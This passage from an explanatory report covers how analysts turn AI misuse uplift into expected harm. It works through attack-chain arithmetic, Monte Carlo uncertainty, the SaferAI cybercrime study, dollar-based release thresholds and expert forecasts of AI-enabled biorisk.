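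A more capable model can also end a plateau, because Hmax and k depend on what the model can do. Suppose losses have levelled off at $95 million a year, under a maximum of $100 million. A new model that only sends more messages could add at most $5 million. One that also convinced people earlier models never fooled could add far more, and data on the earlier models would not show how many such people there are. In biology, a model that could watch a novice work and correct each mistake might enable the novice to carry out written plans that older models already provide, so the risk could rise sharply even if no more people tried.

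## Risk models that turn uplift into expected harm

Before a company releases an AI model, it needs to estimate the added harm in dollars or lives. No single experiment or trend provides that estimate, so a risk model combines evidence on attempts, success and damage.

Murray and colleagues build one in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the steps of an attempt, and the harm from a success.
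3. Estimate these quantities for attackers without useful AI.
4. Choose evidence of what AI can do, usually scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if attackers had AI that achieved a given score.
6. Multiply the quantities together, with their uncertainty, to get the expected harm with AI. Subtracting the baseline gives the marginal risk.

### Multiplying along a chain

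An attack that requires several steps fails if any step fails. Its chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The figures in this example of data theft are invented.

| Step | Without AI | AI doubles the first step | AI improves the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Take control of the network | 50% | 50% | 50% |
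| Copy the data | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Collect a ransom | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| **All four** | **0.12%** | **0.24%** | **2.4%** |

Doubling the success rate of the first step doubles that of the whole chain, but the chain's rate stays very low because the last step almost always fails. Even if AI made the first three steps certain to succeed, the chain would succeed only 1% of the time. With 1,000 attempts a year and $1 million in damage per success, doubling the first step's success rate adds $1.2 million in expected damage a year, while the improvement in the last step adds $22.8 million.

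A step is less of an obstacle if there is more than one way to complete it. If the thieves have a second, independent way to collect the ransom, which works 10% of the time, their chance at that step is

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.10) = 10.9%

and the whole chain succeeds 1.3% of the time. An analyst who overlooked the second route would underestimate the risk by a factor of 11.

Differences in skill can cause a similar error. Suppose half of all attackers succeed 90% of the time at each of four steps, and the other half succeed 10% of the time. The skilled half complete all four steps 66% of the time and the others almost never do, so the overall chance is 33%. Multiplying the average chance at each step, 50%, gives only 0.5⁴, or 6%. This is too low because anyone who gets past the first step is probably skilled, which raises the chance at the second step to 82%. Murray and colleagues therefore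 ask experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before.

### Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

Experts usually give a range as well as a best guess. For quantities such as the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues fit a curve whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an expert thinks there are most likely 10 gangs, but perhaps as few as 5 or as many as 60, the mean is 17.5. Because the mean is higher than the best guess, multiplying best guesses together would understate the expected harm.

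Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to combine several ranges. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the results is the expected harm, and their spread shows the uncertainty.

In a simple case, there are either 100 or 900 attacks a year, and either 1% or 9% of them succeed, with each value equally likely. If the two quantities are independent, the four combinations give 1, 9, 9 and 81 successful attacks, with a mean of 25 and a median of 9. If both are always high or both low, the only possible results are 1 and 81, and the mean rises to 41. Murray and colleagues draw all the values in one run from the same expert, which preserves any general tendency that expert has to pessimism or optimism.

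### The SaferAI study of cyberattacks

In a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, Murray and colleagues applied this method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In one of them, gangs break into small businesses, copy and encrypt their files, and demand a ransom. The baseline estimate is

10 gangs × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

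Most of the $0.8 million is the cost of recovery, about $650,000. The rest is ransom, which averages $165,000 per victim, assuming 30% of victims pay $550,000 each. As a check, the researchers scaled up the gangs' ransom income to cover all the criminals they thought were in the business. This gave about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million the company Chainalysis reported for 2024.

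There is no comparable check on the estimates with AI. The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. Each expert individually made estimates for the small-business scenario, discussed them in a workshop, and then revised them. The scenario required 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted with different professional backgrounds. A human expert reviewed the results for implausible values.

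With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but the researchers also point to a flaw in the estimates, which often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. If the baseline for the number of gangs is 5, 10 and 60, as in the earlier example, and the estimate with AI is 8, 11 and 14, the most likely number rises from 10 to 11 but the mean falls from 17.5 to 11. The same flaw could have made the increases in the other seven scenarios too small.

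The human and simulated experts largely agreed on probabilities, differing by less than 6% on average. On quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities, and this gap widened for more capable AI. One of them gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline.

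Even the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were very uncertain. Their estimates of the number of gangs with AI ranged from about four (5th percentile) to 58 (95th percentile). With everything else at its baseline value, that range would put annual harm between $38 million and $592 million.

The benchmarks are another weak point. The researchers used Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains real software flaws. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, yet phishing showed the largest increase. They estimated ransom sizes using Cybench because it includes cryptography, but noted that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark.

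*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls the outputs of this method "actionable" for purposes such as finding the steps where a safeguard would help most. But Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities. A comparison between two scenarios can still be wrong if the simulated experts narrowed their ranges more in one than in the other.

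### A dollar estimate and a threshold

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used a similar model to look for limits that all AI companies could share. For each type of attack, they calculate

added harm = (attempts × success rate × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

The calculation adds up the results and multiplies the total by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's own service and 2 if the company releases the weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

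They illustrated the method with Claude Mythos Preview. They divided the estimated $500 billion in annual cybercrime damage among ten types of attack, and chose inputs that would add up to that total. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, or $80 billion. They then assumed that AI adds 20% more attempts, which succeed 12% of the time:

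16 million × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

Over all ten types, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion.

| How the company releases the model | Factor | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
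| Use inside the company only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues stress that the release factors are their own assumptions, which nobody has measured. The attack inputs are also uncertain. For break-ins at large companies, they used a success rate of 60%, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate in that test could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives 8.4%, a sevenfold difference that the researchers do not resolve. The difference may be partly because the step values match SaferAI's baseline, which describes gangs without AI.

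The calculation also applies the higher success rates only to the attempts that AI adds. If the existing 80 million phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, the added harm from phishing would rise by $16 billion. Making the same change for all six types of attack where AI raises the success rate would increase the total from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

The $67.9 billion estimate compares Mythos Preview with a world without AI, so it does not measure how much harm withholding the model would prevent. By the same calculation, a model at the level of GPT-5.5 adds $55.9 billion, and an older model that could not complete the simulated attack adds $49.9 billion. If attackers can already use GPT-5.5 freely, the marginal risk of releasing Mythos Preview is $12 billion.

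#### Where to set the limit

Numerical limits are common in other industries. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For AI, Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a reference point. They take the figure from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, but their own total comes mostly from many small crimes.

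To reduce expected harm from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. In the table, only vetted access and internal use meet that target. Expected harm from public access exceeds $1 billion even if total cybercrime damage is at the bottom of its confidence interval, but this result depends on comparing the model with no AI at all and on ignoring defence.

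Anterola and colleagues propose requiring a company to strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at least some of the time within a fixed computing budget. This trigger does not use the dollar figure, and they argue that it would stand even if their harm estimates changed. Outsiders can check it more easily than an estimate of expected harm, but it does not show how much harm the safeguards would prevent.

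### Gross and net harm

The $67.9 billion is gross harm because it leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. Murray and colleagues also leave these out because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster.

Anterola and colleagues tested how much AI-assisted defence could lower their estimate of the harm AI adds. About 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, payment fraud and ransomware against small businesses, where they think this defence is most advanced. If defence cancelled half of the harm AI adds to those crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it cancelled all of that harm, the total would fall to about $18 billion.

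But defensive tools that use AI, such as spam filters, can also stop scams that people would have committed without AI. If these tools prevented 15% of the original $500 billion in damage, or $75 billion, AI would reduce cybercrime damage by about $7 billion overall. The $500 billion estimate also counts spending on defence as damage, so if that spending rose by $10 billion, AI would instead add about $3 billion.

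A fairly small change in the estimate for defence can therefore decide whether AI increases or reduces total harm. No study has measured the defensive effect well, so gross figures should be labelled as gross. Estimates of gross harm can still help a company choose how to release a model. If it first gives a new model only to vetted security teams, those teams can use it to fix flaws while most attackers wait.

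### Biological risk and expert forecasts

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin to set a numerical threshold. There is no usable record of sophisticated attacks from which to estimate how many are attempted, how often they succeed or how much damage they do.

The available tests do not fill the gap. Some are now too easy for the best models, some belong to a single company, and most cover only part of what an attacker would have to do. In its trials of written plans, Anthropic set a warning level at twice the score of people without AI. Two of its models reached 1.82 and 1.97 times that score, but the samples were small and the figures had no confidence intervals, so the true ratios could have been above or below the warning level. Anterola and colleagues would base a future threshold on gains at the hands-on stages,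 not on better planning. They also cite evidence that laboratory automation and specialised design tools are weakening the practical barriers.

Without records or adequate tests, analysts have to ask people for estimates. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. They asked for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. On the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the median rose to 1.5%. The increase and the attributable share are

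1.5% − 0.3% = 1.2 percentage points

(1.5% − 0.3%) / 1.5% = 80%

At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the minimum under the definition, 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

The 80% could be too low or too high. The 0.3% is a forecast for the world as the experts expected it to be, which included some chance that AI would pass the test. If a forecaster put that chance at 10%, her forecast for a world where AI did not pass would be (0.3% − 0.1 × 1.5%)/0.9, or about 0.17%, and the attributable share would be 89%. But a world in which AI passes the test early is probably one in which AI is advancing quickly in other ways too, so the test result itself may account for less than 80%.

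Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. If three experts raise their forecasts from 0.1% to 0.2%, from 0.3% to 1.5%, and from 2% to 2.5%, the median forecast rises by 1.2 percentage points, but the median of the three individual increases is 0.5 percentage points.

The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models' weights private and protected their safeguards against tampering, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. Screening would also hinder attackers who do not use AI, so the forecast does not show how much the companies' measures would achieve alone.

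#### After AI passed the test

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them in April 2025, before the study came out. Given that result, the median expert's answers, taken literally, implied an annual risk of 1.5%.

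Later forecasts were much lower. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts a slightly broader question about 2028 and got a median of 0.3% again, although o3 had passed the test by then. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After they learned that AI had not helped more novices finish the large laboratory trial, the median fell to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them.

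The two surveys questioned different people, so the later results don't prove that the 1.5% was wrong, but they suggest that a high score on a written test matters less than the first group thought. Both surveys predate the most capable models of 2026.

Participants in the later survey also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given that result, their median forecast for a human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. AI therefore multiplied the chance of laboratory success by 5 but the forecast risk of an outbreak by 2.3, and the share attributable to AI was 80% for laboratory success and 57% for outbreaks. The difference may partly reflect the inclusion of laboratory accidents in "human-caused" outbreaks.

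#### A model of lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models attacks by individuals or very small groups as a chain of six inputs, from the number of people with the relevant training to the deaths in an epidemic. In his main scenario, AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. This is partly because he assumes science graduates are less likely to try than specialists.

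Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own inputs. Their medians were 0.1% without the new capabilities and 0.6% with them. The attributable share is about 85% on Righetti's figures and 83% on the reviewers', close to the 80% from the first survey. But Righetti also co-authored that survey and drew on forecasting data for his model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent studies.

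Righetti estimates 12,000 additional deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. OpenAI's framework treats harm at that level as severe. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 additional deaths, or about $50 billion at the same value per life, which is below that level.

Both estimates use the median of a very skewed distribution, but expected harm is the mean. Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000, with a median of 14,000. If the logarithms of the results were normally distributed, the mean would be about four times the median. Using the mean instead of the median could therefore change whether a model crosses the threshold.

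Rare large losses affect cyber models in the same way. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and one costs $500 million, the average is about $6 million. An expert who bases an estimate on a typical attack would miss five-sixths of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling the extremes separately and reporting the probability that losses exceed a given amount.

### Why publish such uncertain numbers?

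Murray and colleagues reply that a model with explicit numbers at least shows where people disagree. Two experts who both say that AI "significantly" increases cybercrime may mean very different increases. If they fill in the same model, they may find they agree on how often attacks succeed and disagree only about the number of gangs, which investigators could study. Righetti put his model on a website so that readers could enter their own assumptions.

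They also argue that modellers can learn from numerical predictions that turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, something in it needs correcting. This argument is good for large predicted increases in common crimes. It is weaker for an increase of 20%, which existing data on cybercrime could easily miss, and it hardly applies to epidemics with an annual probability of 1%.

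Publishing the numbers also creates a risk that people may quote the central figure without the range or the assumptions. The best use of these models for now is to vary one input at a time and see whether the decision changes. In the calculation for Mythos Preview, replacing the 60% success rate with 8.4% lowers the total by less than a quarter, while changing the baseline from no AI to GPT-5.5 lowers it by more than 80%. An analyst with limited time should therefore first find out which models attackers can already use.

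In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI advances rapidly and $46 billion if it advances slowly. For 2026, the forecasts were $31 billion and $25 billion. The FBI's total for 2026 will soon show which was closer, but it may not show why, because the $6.3 billion Binance theft alone would exceed the $6 billion gap between the two forecasts if it appeared in the FBI's figures.
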